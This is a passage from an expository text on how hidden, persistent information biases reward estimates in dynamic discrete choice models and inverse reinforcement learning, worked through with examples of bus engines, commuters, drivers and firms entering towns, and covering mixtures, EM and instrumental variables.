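Berry and Compiani also explain why this simplicity is fragile. The recorded state depends partly on past decisions, which responded to past hidden information. If that information persists, it is correlated with the recorded state and also influences the current decision, which is confounding as defined earlier. The demonstrator's own behaviour creates the correlation, even if no seller sets prices according to quality.

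Suppose half of a fleet's engines are sturdy and half are weak, and only the superintendent knows which. At 100,000 miles he replaces 10 per cent of the sturdy engines and 50 per cent of the weak ones. At 200,000 miles he replaces 12 per cent of the sturdy engines still running and 55 per cent of the weak ones. The replacement rate rises with mileage for both kinds, but the overall rate falls from 30 to 27 per cent because only 36 per cent of the engines still running at 200,000 miles are weak. An analyst who sees only mileage concludes that engines become cheaper to keep as they age. *Sequential Monte Carlo Methods for Estimating Dynamic Microeconomic Models* (Blevins, 2016) describes the general problem as a dynamic form of sample selection bias.

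Something like this may have affected the bus study. Rust's estimated replacement probability levels off at about 7 per cent a month at high mileage. When Zurcher was asked which of several curves best represented his behaviour, he also chose ones that level off. Rust attributed this to mechanics replacing individual parts as they fail, so that an engine with 400,000 miles on it contains many newer parts. That is plausible, but the number of newer parts is itself a lasting hidden fact, which the workshop knows and the model omits. The survival of sturdy engines to high mileage would also flatten the curve.

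Keeping the Gumbel distribution for the shocks is not enough to preserve the softmax rule. In the preliminary draft *Dynamic Discrete Choice Copula Models*, Shephard (2026) points out that each month's shocks can have exactly this distribution across all buses but a different one among buses with a particular history.

### A habit that does not exist

The error is easiest to see when the recorded state is what the person did last time. Suppose a log shows whether each of many commuters cycled to work each day. Half of them have a shower at the office. Who has one never changes and isn't recorded in the log. The probability of cycling on any given day is 0.9 for commuters with a shower and 0.1 for the others. Nobody has formed a habit, and switching is no harder than repeating the previous day's choice.

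Someone who cycled yesterday has a shower with probability 0.9, so the chance that they cycle today is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

For someone who did not cycle yesterday, it is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The log odds of cycling are therefore +1.52 after a cycling day and −1.52 after any other day. An analyst who ignores the showers attributes the difference of 3.03 to an effect of yesterday's choice on today's payoff, when the true effect is zero. The analyst could interpret it as a habit, or as a penalty of 1.52 units for every switch in either direction. Assuming that commuters plan ahead does not change this result. Tomorrow's recorded state depends only on today's choice, so the future value of cycling is the same whatever the person did yesterday and cancels when the two cases are compared.

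The mistake matters once somebody acts on it. If a transport strike forces everyone to cycle for one day, the habit model predicts that 82 per cent will cycle the next day, but only 50 per cent will, the same share as before the strike.

A longer history offers a partial check. After two cycling days in a row, the chance of a third is 89 per cent. If the person cycled yesterday but not the day before, it is 50 per cent. A habit that depends only on yesterday would give 82 per cent in both cases, so the analyst can reject it by comparing the two. But a habit that builds up over several days would also produce a gap, so the analyst needs some further reason to prefer the hidden shower as the explanation.

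The hidden fact need not be permanent. It could be a sore knee that comes and goes, rather than the shower. If the knee has a 10 per cent chance of changing each day, the false habit is worth 2.26. At 25 per cent it is worth 1.33, and it falls to zero only at 50 per cent, when the knee's state today does not help predict its state tomorrow.

### State dependence and heterogeneity

People may repeat a choice because past choices affect present payoffs, which economists call state dependence, or because people differ in lasting, hidden ways, which they call heterogeneity. Aguirregabiria and Mira discuss the problem of telling these apart in Keane and Wolpin's model of young men's careers. A man may stay in an occupation because changing is unpleasant or because he is unusually good at the work, and an analyst who ignores lasting differences in skill misjudges how unpleasant changing is. The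 analyst may also overestimate how much schooling and experience raise wages, since people with more skill of a given kind choose the schooling and jobs that suit it.

Even when a model allows for hidden differences, its results can depend on the form those differences are assumed to take. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* recounts a dispute about women's employment, in which the consensus had been that heterogeneity was very important. Hyslop (1999) added gradually fading hidden shocks to a model with both heterogeneity and state dependence, and the importance of heterogeneity fell substantially. Some of what had looked like permanent differences between women could equally have been temporary shocks that carried over from one year to the next.

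Shephard shows the direction of the error in a simulation where the truth is known. Simulated workers choose between two occupations, and there is genuine state dependence because each period spent in an occupation raises later wages there by 0.4 on a log scale. Between the first two periods, 40 per cent of workers change occupation when shocks are memoryless, but only 21 per cent do when shocks are strongly persistent, although the reward for experience is the same.

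For the full experiment, Shephard generated 1,000 datasets for each combination of settings, with 100 or 1,000 workers followed for three, five or ten periods. A model that wrongly assumed memoryless shocks overestimated the value of experience when the true shocks persisted, and underestimated it when they tended to reverse. The error shrank as the histories lengthened, though the estimated wage gap between the occupations stayed wrong. With 1,000 workers and ten periods, a model that allowed for persistence recovered the true value of 0.4 on average. With 100 workers and three periods, its average estimate was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.31, so a correct model of the shocks helps little when there are few workers and short histories.

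### Persistent shocks in the bus data

Rust tested conditional independence by adding last month's decision to the model that predicts this month's. If the assumption holds, last month's decision should not improve the prediction once mileage is known. The test rejected the assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and more strongly for all the buses together (p = 0.000004), but not for the 1975 buses (p = 0.15). Rust suspected lasting differences between buses and suggested analysing more uniform groups separately.

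The result for the 1975 buses is only weak reassurance. Last month's decision was "replace" only in the month after a replacement, when the odometer count had just gone back to zero, and "keep" for the rest of an engine's life. The test could therefore hardly detect a hidden condition that lasted as long as the engine. Mileage also showed signs of lasting influences. In the raw data, a bus that covered more miles than usual one month tended to do so the next, perhaps because it stayed on the same route. This pattern was no longer significant at the 1 per cent level after Rust grouped the mileage into intervals.

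Norets designed a method that lets the shock to maintenance costs persist. This month's shock is a fraction ρ of last month's plus fresh noise, and it resets to zero when Zurcher replaces the engine. The replacement cost has its own shock, which is new each month. The method alternates between random draws of plausible histories of the hidden shocks and random draws of the parameters, which avoids computing the average over hidden histories directly. Shephard reports that Norets found limited evidence of persistence in the original data, with average estimates of ρ near zero.

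Others have reached different answers. By Shephard's account, Reich (2018) used a similar model but calculated the average numerically, one low-dimensional step at a time. Reich's estimate of persistence was large but imprecise, and the estimates of Zurcher's costs changed substantially. Blevins used a particle filter, which carries forward many guesses about the hidden state and gives more weight to those that predict the recorded behaviour well. Blevins found strong evidence of persistence, especially for the 1975 buses, which had passed Rust's test. But the model also let the hidden state affect how mileage grew, so this persistence isn't purely a matter of maintenance costs.

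Shephard's own approach uses a copula, a function that links random quantities without changing their individual distributions. The shocks keep their Gumbel distribution, and a hidden rank indicates roughly how high the current shock is within it. The rank moves between a few levels from month to month. Given the rank, the choice probabilities are weighted sums of softmax formulas, so the analyst can solve the model without simulation. With eight levels, the estimates for all the buses together were as follows.

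| Zurcher's assumed foresight | Shock to maintenance costs | Replacement cost | Running-cost slope | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans far ahead | Memoryless | 9.76 | 2.63 | −6,059.8 |
| Plans far ahead | Persistent | 10.14 | 2.90 | −6,059.4 |
| Current month only | Memoryless | 7.31 | 70.28 | −6,066.2 |
| Current month only | Persistent | 8.20 | 100.93 | −6,063.1 |

If Zurcher is assumed to plan ahead, allowing shocks to persist raises the estimated replacement cost by about 4 per cent and the estimated running-cost slope by about 10 per cent. The rank correlation between one month's shock and the next is roughly 0.7, which Shephard describes as substantial. But persistence improves the log-likelihood by only 0.4, so a model without memory fits the record almost as well, and a standard test would come nowhere near rejecting it.

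Persistent shocks make more difference to the short-sighted model of Zurcher, raising its running-cost slope by 44 per cent. They also reduce the planning model's lead in log-likelihood from 6.4 points to 3.7. The smaller lead would still satisfy the usual test, but part of the evidence that Zurcher plans ahead came from assuming that his private information never lasted more than a month.

These results show that the estimated costs can be fairly stable under one model of persistence and change a great deal under another, even for a dataset that economists have studied for almost forty years. They don't settle how persistent Zurcher's private information was.

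### What the analyst must assume about the hidden process

All these methods replace the assumption of no memory with a more detailed assumption about memory. The analyst has to specify which payoff the hidden variable enters, how it starts, how far back its memory goes and whether the demonstrator's actions change it. Norets and Shephard both let maintenance costs persist, but Norets's shock disappears with the old engine, while Shephard's rank follows the same transition probabilities whether or not Zurcher replaces the engine. Shephard's assumption suits a hard route or a careless driver better than a worn part. This difference alone could lead to different estimates from the same record.

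The methods of Norets and Shephard also keep some memoryless randomness. Norets explains that a fresh shock with a wide enough range makes every sequence of choices possible. Without one, the model might again assign probability zero to some recorded choices.

More flexible assumptions make the hidden process harder to distinguish from habit. If the process could take any form, the analyst could attribute all repetition to it and none to habit. The commuters' log would then be consistent with showers, habits or any mixture of the two. The analyst must restrict the process to tell these explanations apart, and the results are only as credible as the restrictions. Hu and Shum have proved that short histories can be enough when the hidden process is simple and the record varies sufficiently, while Berry and Compiani rely on instruments, such as past market conditions that influenced earlier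 decisions but not today's.

### Sirens, pallor and purposes

Whether a hidden fact counts as memoryless depends partly on how often the log records a decision. Suppose a driver hears a siren for 30 seconds and pulls over. In a log of route choices with one entry per trip, the siren is gone by the next entry and could be treated as a private shock. In a log with ten entries per second, it lasts for 300 entries. Later entries also show signs of it, since other cars soon pull over and an ambulance may appear on camera. The siren has already slowed the car and keeps the driver braking, so an analyst who treated it as a private shock would tend to infer that drivers who are going slowly want to go slower still.

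Recording less often can therefore make the assumption more accurate. In the sore knee example, an analyst who kept only the data from every tenth day would find a false habit of 0.28 instead of 2.26. But thinning the data would also hide a real habit that worked from one day to the next, so it can't show whether a habit is real or false.

A patient's pallor is harder to treat as a shock without memory, because it can last for days and whatever causes it affects the next recorded state. Suppose half the patients with the same recorded signs are pale. Of the pale patients, 80 per cent will have low blood pressure tomorrow without treatment and 36 per cent with it. Of the others, 10 per cent will have it whether or not they are treated. Low blood pressure counts as 10 units of harm and the treatment's side effects as 2.2. Doctors who weigh these harms, with the usual private shocks, treat 90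 per cent of pale patients and 10 per cent of the rest.

In the log, 33 per cent of treated patients have low blood pressure the next day, compared with 17 per cent of untreated ones, so the treatment appears to do harm. Yet the doctors treat half of all patients, which under the softmax rule means that they find treating and not treating equally attractive. An analyst who knows how much doctors dislike low blood pressure can explain this only by supposing that they gain about 1.6 units from giving the treatment itself, when in fact they lose 2.2. This error would occur even if pallor vanished overnight, because it comes from pallor's effect on the next day's blood pressure. If pallor lasts, the analyst also faces the problem of the weak engines, made harder because treatment changes the hidden condition.

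Maximum entropy IRL is vulnerable to the same problems, because it shares the memoryless model's equations and its standard form has no variable for a hidden condition that lasts. How it accounts for persistence depends on the reward features the analyst has chosen. If one feature counts how often the commuters change between cycling and not cycling, the method matches the recorded rate of 18 per cent by giving each change a penalty of 1.52. If the only feature is the number of days cycled, the method matches that total with a commuter who tosses a coin every morning, so the effect of the hidden shower appears as a preference for randomness.

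Of the three, a computer user's purpose most clearly violates conditional independence. Someone booking a flight or preparing a budget usually keeps that aim for the whole session. The aim influences nearly every click, and the screen is largely the result of earlier clicks made for the same reason. A log of screens and clicks would show people staying in a spreadsheet once they have opened it. An assistant trained on a reward that penalises changing applications would tend to stay in the spreadsheet even when the budget required a figure from an email. An assistant trained without that penalty would switch between applications aimlessly, though in the right overall proportions.

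Aguirregabiria and Mira suggest that conditional independence may not be too restrictive when the data include many variables that vary and help to explain behaviour. A microphone would record the siren, and a photograph might capture pallor. A sensor can't record a purpose, but the user could state it at the start of the session. The analyst would then need to know whether the user stuck to it.

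## Hidden types: differences between demonstrators that stay fixed

Some hidden facts about a demonstrator stay fixed for the whole record. A commuter either has a shower at the office or doesn't, and a cautious doctor will probably still be cautious next month. Fixed differences are easier to model than conditions that come and go, because the analyst can give each demonstrator a single label, called a type. But the record doesn't include these labels, so the analyst must infer from the choices alone how common each type is and what its members want.

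The finite mixture model assumes that each demonstrator belongs to one of K types. Type k makes up a share w(k) of the population and has its own reward function, and therefore its own policy π_k(a|x). Within a type, the private shocks are memoryless as before. If the types do not affect how the recorded state evolves, the probability of one person's choices, given the states they passed through, is

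Σ w(k) · π_k(a₁|x₁) · π_k(a₂|x₂) · … · π_k(a_T|x_T), summed over the types k.

Because the model sums over types, a person's early choice changes the probabilities assigned to their possible types, and so changes the prediction for all their later choices. In Keane and Wolpin's model of careers, men of different types have different mixtures of ability across occupations.

### Two kinds of driver

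Suppose many drivers each make three trips between the same two towns, and a log shows whether they took the main road or a shorter road beside a canal each time. There are two types of driver. Forty per cent have an 80 per cent chance of taking the canal road on each trip, and the other 60 per cent have a 30 per cent chance. Only a driver's type carries over from one trip to the next.

With one trip per driver, the analyst can learn only that half of all trips use the canal road. That would also happen if every driver tossed a coin, or if half the drivers always took one road and half the other. A second trip per driver rules out these two explanations but leaves many others. If the analyst knows that there are two types, a third trip is enough to identify them.

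Let m₁ be the share of drivers who take the canal road on a given trip, m₂ the share who take it on two given trips, and m₃ the share who take it on all three. Here these are 0.5, 0.31 and 0.221. Write p and q for the two types' frequencies. Both numbers satisfy z² = (p + q)z − pq. Averaging this equation over drivers, then multiplying it by z and averaging again, gives

m₂ = (p + q)m₁ − pq

m₃ = (p + q)m₂ − pq·m₁.

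The solution is p + q = (m₃ − m₁m₂) / (m₂ − m₁²) = 0.066 / 0.06 = 1.1 and pq = 0.24, so the frequencies must be 0.8 and 0.3. The shares then follow from m₁. By the same counting, T repetitions of one two-way choice can separate at most (T + 1)/2 types, so separating three types would take at least five trips.

### Expectation-maximisation, step by step

Real records are noisier than this, and the demonstrators face changing states and plan ahead. Economists usually estimate the types with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Barkley, in *Dynamic Structural Econometrics*, describes as a convenient way to compute maximum likelihood estimates when the data are incomplete. Here the missing data are each person's type. *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models With Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2011) adapts the algorithm to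 sequential choices, both for types that stay fixed and for types that change. An earlier draft, *CCP Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2007), sets out four steps that the analyst repeats until the estimates converge.

A rough starting guess for the drivers is two equally common types, one using the canal road on 70 per cent of trips and the other on 40 per cent.

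1. Compute the probability that each driver belongs to each type, given all of that driver's choices. Three canal trips have probability 0.7³ = 0.343 for the first type and 0.4³ = 0.064 for the second, so such a driver belongs to the first type with probability 0.343/0.407, or 84 per cent. For drivers with two, one and no canal trips, the figures are 60, 30 and 11 per cent.
2. Average these probabilities over all drivers to update the shares. The first type's share falls from 50 to 46 per cent.
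3. Fit each type's reward, counting every driver towards both types in proportion to the probabilities from the first step. The canal road is now worth 0.85 units more than the main road to the first type and 0.72 units less to the second.
4. Update each type's choice probabilities, either from the fitted model or from the weighted frequencies in the log. In this simple case both give 70 and 33 per cent.

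Further rounds slowly bring the estimates to the true values of 40, 80 and 30 per cent. In their simulations, Arcidiacono and Miller compared log-likelihoods 25 rounds apart and stopped only when the difference had been below one ten-millionth twice.

The fourth step matters more when demonstrators plan ahead, because the choice probabilities can stand in for the future. Under the softmax rule, the value of a bus at mileage x′ is the value of replacing its engine there minus log π_k(replace|x′). A replacement resets the odometer count, so its value is the same at every mileage and cancels when the analyst compares keeping with replacing:

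log [π_k(keep|x) / π_k(replace|x)] = r_k(x,keep) − r_k(x,replace) − β Σ [p(x′|x,keep) − p(x′|x,replace)] log π_k(replace|x′).

The last term uses only next month's replacement probabilities, which the analyst has from the previous round. The third step is then an ordinary softmax regression, and the analyst never has to solve the soft Bellman equation. Arcidiacono and Miller use the term finite dependence for the general property that different choices today can lead back to the same state after a few periods, so that everything beyond that point cancels. Where this property fails, analysts can approximate the future terms with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that updates value estimates from the states that actually came next. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2019) do this in *Temporal-Difference Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* and combine it with EM to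 allow for permanent types.

The procedure estimates the mix of types in the population but does not identify each person's type. Even if the true values are known, a driver with two canal trips out of three has only a 58 per cent probability of belonging to the first type. Observing more trips by the same driver would change that probability, but observing more drivers would not.

### When the record is rich enough

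Variation in the recorded state reduces the number of periods needed. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, prove that three periods can be enough for any finite number of types if the recorded state takes at least as many values as there are types and evolves in the same way for everyone. The types must also respond differently enough when the state changes. If the log also showed whether each day was dry, wet or icy, three trips could separate three types of driver, but not if one type's choice probabilities were always the average of the other two types'. When past choices affect present ones, Kasahara and Shimotsu need about six periods and a process whose rules stay fixed over time. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification of mixtures of dynamic discrete choices*, also identify the types from three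 effective observations, without outside information about how the types are ordered.

The requirement that types respond differently is hard to verify. Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, quotes Kasahara and Shimotsu's remark that the data cannot test it, and sets out to derive it from assumptions about the reward instead. In Bunting's model, the type is a set of weights in a linear reward and may vary continuously from person to person. In one application, taxi drivers decide when to end a shift, and they may differ by any amount in how much they value extra earnings. The analyst must know the discount factor and the distribution of the private shocks, and must observe some continuous variation in a variable that affects the payoff. The type may be related to the first recorded state in any way, but it must not affect how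 the state evolves.

Identifying hidden states that change over time takes more observations. Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, use five consecutive observations of each demonstrator, and suggest Zurcher's health or the weather as hidden states in the bus study. Their proof divides the record into past, present and future. Given the current hidden state and the current record, the past doesn't help predict the future. A table showing how past records predict future ones must therefore factor through the hidden state. Comparing such tables for different present records isolates the hidden states as the eigenvectors of a matrix.

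The argument requires that yesterday's hidden state has no direct effect on today's recorded state once today's hidden state is known. A patient whose pallor cleared overnight but still lowered their blood pressure in the morning would violate this. The tables must also be invertible, which rules out a continuous hidden state, such as gradual engine wear, when everything in the record is discrete. Each hidden state must also affect the comparison between tables differently. Bunting points out that in Hu and Shum's published version the choice probabilities cancel from this comparison, so a permanent type that affects only choices has no effect on it. Hu and Shum must therefore assume that the type affects how the recorded state evolves, while Bunting's proof assumes that it doesn't.

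Another option is to avoid estimating the types at all. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2018), in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*, compare histories whose relative frequency does not depend on the type. Suppose each driver has a personal liking α for the canal road, and having taken it last time adds a habit h to the log odds of taking it again. Write M for a trip on the main road and C for one beside the canal. Compare drivers whose four trips went MMCC with drivers whose trips went MCMC. Both groups started and finished on the same roads and took each road twice. For a driver of any type, the ratio of the two probabilities is

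P(M after M) · P(C after C) / [P(C after M) · P(M after C)] = exp h.

The liking α cancels, so if MMCC is twice as common as MCMC, the habit is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, whatever the mix of types. As with the commuters, planning ahead does not change this, because the future value of each road is added to α and cancels with it.

With this method, the analyst doesn't have to assume how many types there are or how they relate to the first trip. But the type must enter the payoff separately from past choices, and the comparison depends on the softmax form. When payoffs also depend on how long the demonstrator has kept to the same choice, Aguirregabiria and colleagues can recover some parameters for short-sighted people that they cannot recover for planners. The method also doesn't estimate how many drivers like the canal road, which the analyst needs to know to predict what would happen if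 the road closed.

### How the recovery fails

Short histories are the most common difficulty. In the example, 43 per cent of the drivers took the same road on all three trips, and if every driver's reward were estimated separately, each of these drivers would appear to have an infinite preference for that road. Aguirregabiria and colleagues note that adding more people does not remove the resulting bias when each history stays short.

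Mixtures avoid infinite estimates by pooling the drivers, but they work poorly when the types are alike. The formula for p + q divides by m₂ − m₁², which equals w(1 − w)(p − q)², where w is the first type's share. This divisor is 0.06 in the example. If the types' frequencies differed by 10 percentage points instead of 50, it would be 0.0024. With 1,000 drivers, its sampling error would be about 0.005, so the estimate of p + q would be unreliable.

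A model with the wrong number of types may fit the data as well as the correct one. Suppose there are three equally common types, who take the canal road on 10, 50 and 90 per cent of their trips. A model with two equally common types, with frequencies of 17 and 83 per cent, reproduces the share of drivers showing each pattern of three trips exactly. An analyst who used it would miss the third of drivers who are indifferent between the roads and conclude that everyone has a firm preference. Observing a fourth trip would help only a little, because 24.0 per cent of drivers would take the canal road all four times, compared with the 23.4 per cent that the two-type model predicts. Bunting explains that the data generally give only a lower limit on the number of types, although the stronger assumptions of that model determine the number exactly, as long as it is finite.

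The type may also be correlated with the first recorded state, because recording seldom starts when the behaviour does. In *Supplement to “Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2011) simulated buses of two hidden types that all began at zero miles, and fitted the model only to periods 11 to 30. They had assigned the types at random, but by period 11 buses of the type that gets new engines more often would tend to have lower mileage. It would therefore be wrong to assume the same mix of types at every first recorded mileage, so they let the probability of each type depend on that mileage. Aguirregabiria and colleagues warn that an analyst cannot learn the form of this dependence from the data alone, and that assuming the wrong form can badly bias the estimates.

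When types affect how the state evolves, the analyst can't estimate a single set of transitions for everybody. Suppose some drivers have lorries, which take 20 minutes longer on the canal road, and the log doesn't record the vehicle. If the analyst uses the average travel time for every driver, the lorry drivers will seem to dislike canals. EM can handle this by estimating separate transitions for each type, but only if the analyst allows for the possibility that they differ, and the three-period result no longer applies.

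### Multiple intentions and hidden contexts

IRL researchers meet the same problem when a set of demonstrations mixes people with different aims. Multi-intention IRL assumes that each trajectory (one recorded run of states and actions) comes from one of several reward functions. A standard algorithm is again EM, which computes the probability that each trajectory came from each reward function, then runs IRL once per reward function with the trajectories weighted by those probabilities. This is the finite mixture model with trajectories in place of people, and the same conditions apply.

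In work on hidden contexts, the expert sees something that the data omit. Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity*, give the example of a teacher who adapts to each student's unrecorded learning style. Their method, Experts-as-Priors, first uses the demonstrations to estimate how common each context is, assuming that the expert follows a softmax rule with a known level of competence. The learner then teaches one new student. It repeatedly draws a context from its current beliefs, teaches as though that context were the true one, and uses the rewards to revise its beliefs.

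Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many distributions over contexts can fit the demonstrations equally well. In their simplest setting each demonstration is a single action, so the problem is the same as seeing only one trip per driver. They either assume a particular form for the distribution or choose the least informative one that fits. A distribution chosen either way would be a weak basis for claims about what experts value, but it is more defensible as a starting point for a learner that can correct itself. This correction depends on the context staying fixed. For example, if a coin toss before every attempt decides which of two actions is right, past rewards don't help the learner choose the next action.

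Demonstration sets meet some of the economists' conditions better than others. A robot trajectory may contain hundreds of steps, far more than six, but successive steps often show nearly the same situation. The proofs require the recorded state to vary in ways that make the types respond differently. This requirement is easier to meet when the reward is linear in a few features, as in Bunting's model, because what a demonstrator does in one state is then informative about others. A large neural network that can assign any reward to any state lacks this advantage. Robot controls are also continuous, whereas most of the proofs concern finite sets of actions. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends the theory to people who make discrete and continuous choices at once, such as whether to work and how much to spend. That proof requires more than six observations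 of each person and assumes that the continuous choice always rises with its private shock.

The other conditions look harder to meet. A person who writes one answer to one prompt, or rates one pair of AI answers with some unrecorded context in mind, provides a single observation. Demonstrators often arrange the scene before recording starts, so the first state already reflects their purpose. A skilled operator's arm movements also change the scene differently from a beginner's, which makes the transitions depend on the type. Many datasets do not show which trajectories came from the same person, so an analyst can assign types only to trajectories, not to people. If one person contributes ten trajectories with ten different purposes, an analyst using multi-intention IRL may mistake them for the work of several kinds of people.

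### A different taste or a known fact

Recovering the types perfectly still does not reveal what distinguishes them. Under the softmax rule, the canal road is worth 1.4 units more than the main road to the first type of driver and 0.8 units less to the second. Perhaps the second type dislikes driving beside water. Or all the drivers might want the same thing, with the canal road worth 1.4 units more to everybody because it is shorter, but only the second type knows about potholes that lower its value by 2.2 units. Since 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, the two explanations give every driver the same choice probabilities on every trip. Observing more drivers or longer histories of the same trip cannot distinguish them, and EM returns the same pair of reward functions in both cases.

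If the types differ in taste, a navigation assistant should ask each new user how they feel about driving beside water. If the types differ in knowledge, it should find out about the road surface and warn everyone. Asking users which road they prefer would then do harm, because the uninformed ones would choose the canal road and lose 0.8 units per trip. Conversely, an assistant that mistook a dislike of water for a warning about the surface would send everyone along the main road, and drivers who like the canal would lose 1.4 units per trip.

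Experts-as-Priors infers the context by trying actions and observing rewards. This works well in the teaching example, because a learning style is a fact about the student and the student's progress reveals it. But the method takes the reward signal as given. If the contexts were the tastes of different teachers, somebody would have to decide whose satisfaction counted as reward before the method could be used.

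The most direct test is to change what people know. Suppose the analyst gives all the drivers an accurate report on the canal road. If the report describes the potholes, and the first type's use of the road falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the types differed in knowledge. If the report shows that the surface is sound, and the second type believes it but still avoids the road, the types probably differ in taste. Records of the same person's choices in other places also help. Someone who dislikes driving beside water should avoid riverside roads elsewhere, whereas knowing about these potholes affects choices only here. Removing identities from a dataset, often for good privacy reasons, makes this comparison impossible.

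Outcomes provide a third kind of evidence. Arcidiacono and Miller's 2007 draft shows that if the record includes an outcome that depends on the hidden type, the analyst can estimate the mix of types and each type's choice probabilities without modelling the whole decision problem. A log of tyre repairs might show that the canal road damages the cars of both types. This would establish that the potholes exist and that users need a warning, but not that the drivers who stay away had heard of them.

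People who change their behaviour after an experience may have learned about the world or about their own tastes, and watching them does not always show which. In one simulation in the 2007 draft, teenagers do not know how much they will enjoy drugs until they try them, and the experience then shapes their later choices. A driver who takes the canal road once and never returns has probably learned something, but it could be that the road has potholes or that they hate driving beside water. Only the potholes are a reason to redirect other drivers.

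## Instruments: variation that hidden information does not touch

The transport strike imagined earlier made every commuter cycle for a day. No more people than usual would cycle the day after, which would show that their apparent habit was false. The analyst could work this out without knowing who had a shower at the office, how many types of commuter there were or how long the hidden facts lasted. The strike is an instrument, a recorded variable that changes the recorded state for reasons unrelated to the hidden information.

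### Three conditions

An instrument must meet three conditions. It must be unrelated to the hidden information u (independence), it must shift the recorded state x (relevance), and it must affect today's choice only through x (exclusion).

The strike plausibly meets all three conditions. Nobody timed it according to who had a shower, it changed what people did that day, and the trains ran normally the next morning. If some trains had still been cancelled, exclusion would have failed, as some people would have cycled because they had no train. The strike raised the share who cycled yesterday by 50 percentage points and the share who cycle today by none. Dividing the second change by the first gives an estimated effect of yesterday's choice of 0/50, or zero, compared with a gap of 64 points in the raw log.

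Berry and Compiani use the example of a firm deciding whether to operate in a town. Opening costs money that the firm can't get back by leaving, so a firm that opened when the town was large may well stay after it shrinks. Past population therefore helps predict whether the town has a firm now, even though today's profits depend only on today's population. They also suggest past regulation as an instrument for whether a firm is in a market, and the past cost of investment as an instrument for a firm's current capital.

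The analyst can check from the log whether an instrument is relevant, since the log records both the instrument and the state. Independence and exclusion involve u, so the analyst has to argue for them from knowledge of the setting. In the town example, independence is the weaker assumption, because a town that used to be large may still have better roads, which lower a firm's costs today.

Even a perfect instrument removes only confounding. If the shop described earlier had set its prices at random, averaging would still have left the estimated price coefficient at −0.60 instead of −1.

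### From past market size to a set of policies

A regression with instruments works best when the hidden information simply adds to the outcome. But a firm's choice to open or stay out has only two possible values, and the hidden information determines which side of a threshold the firm falls on. Berry and Compiani therefore look for every policy consistent with the data and the instrument, which usually leaves a range of policies.

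Suppose 200 towns now have the same population, but 100 of them used to be large and the other 100 small. Each has room for one firm. The hidden information is the local cost of doing business. This year an existing firm stays open if its town is among the cheapest 80 of its group, and a new firm opens if its town is among the cheapest 30. The analyst sees only this:

| | Had a firm last year | Firm stayed | No firm last year | New firm opened |
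|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formerly large towns | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Formerly small towns | 20 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

In the pooled log, 91 per cent of existing firms stayed and 11 per cent of empty towns gained a firm. The true thresholds are 80 and 30 per cent. Existing firms were in the cheap towns, so being in a town already appears to matter more in the log than it does.

To use the instrument, the analyst assumes that firms operate where costs are low enough and that staying is never harder than entering. Eighty firms are open in the formerly large towns, and all of them must meet the threshold for staying, so that threshold is at least 80 per cent. Ten firms there closed, so it is at most 90 per cent. Among the formerly small towns, any with costs low enough for a newcomer would have a firm this year, whether or not it had one last year. Only 30 do, so the entry threshold is at most 30 per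 cent. Ten firms entered, so it is at least 10 per cent.

Combining the two groups in this way requires independence, so that hidden costs are distributed the same way in both groups, and exclusion, so that the same thresholds apply to both. An analyst who didn't know the towns' past size could say only that the threshold for staying lies between 55 and 95 per cent and the threshold for entry between 5 and 55 per cent.

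The analyst then works out which payoffs are consistent with the remaining policies. This means solving Bellman's equation for each candidate combination of yearly profit, opening cost and persistence of the hidden costs, and keeping the candidate if the resulting policy is still in the set. Longer records also narrow the range of possible persistence. If market conditions and hidden costs never changed, a firm that found it worthwhile to open would never close, so one town where a firm opens and later closes rules out permanent costs.

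Berry and Compiani tested the method on 50,000 simulated markets with persistent hidden costs. In one test, a new rule raised yearly running costs and slightly lowered the cost of opening, and the true effect after five years was a loss of 0.12 firms per market. The method estimated a loss of 0.11 to 0.17 when the instrument fixed the first recorded state in three quarters of the markets, and 0.10 to 0.29 when it fixed that state in half of them. A standard method that assumes memoryless shocks gave single estimates of 0.32 and 0.37, both far too high.

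They also studied ready-mix concrete plants in 428 isolated American markets from 1994 to 2005. Their instrument was the growth of local household incomes between 1969 and 1989, which they assume is unrelated to hidden profits after accounting for current construction employment. The 95 per cent interval for the opening cost was 2.55 to 2.73 in the model's units, compared with 1.44 to 1.46 when they assumed memoryless shocks. A likely reason is that a firm with good hidden conditions expects them to last, so it has more to gain from opening. Only a higher cost can then explain why so few firms open.

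The two models predict very different effects from a subsidy for new plants. After five years, the memoryless model predicts 0.34 to 0.38 more firms per market, and the instrument-based model predicts 0.05 to 0.10 more. These figures come from a 2019 draft of the paper, which Berry and Compiani published in 2023. They depend on the instrument being valid, and it may not be, because income growth in the 1970s could have raised land prices in ways that still affect concrete plants.

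The method allows hidden information that is specific to each demonstrator and lasts for years, as is the case in most demonstrations. However, it generally gives a range of possible payoffs rather than a single estimate, and the analyst has to search for that range. For the concrete plants, the full list of restrictions was too long to use, so Berry and Compiani chose 614 of them. They warn that searching over all candidate payoffs, as they did, becomes impractical in more complicated models.

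### A regression on adjacent periods

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2018), in *Linear IV Regression Estimators for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, get single estimates by restricting what can be hidden. Each person still has memoryless private shocks, but everything else missing from the record must be the same for everyone in a market at a given time, like the weather in a city. These shared conditions may persist and may be correlated with the recorded ones. The analyst counts the choices of many people in one market and period, which holds the shared conditions fixed without measuring them.

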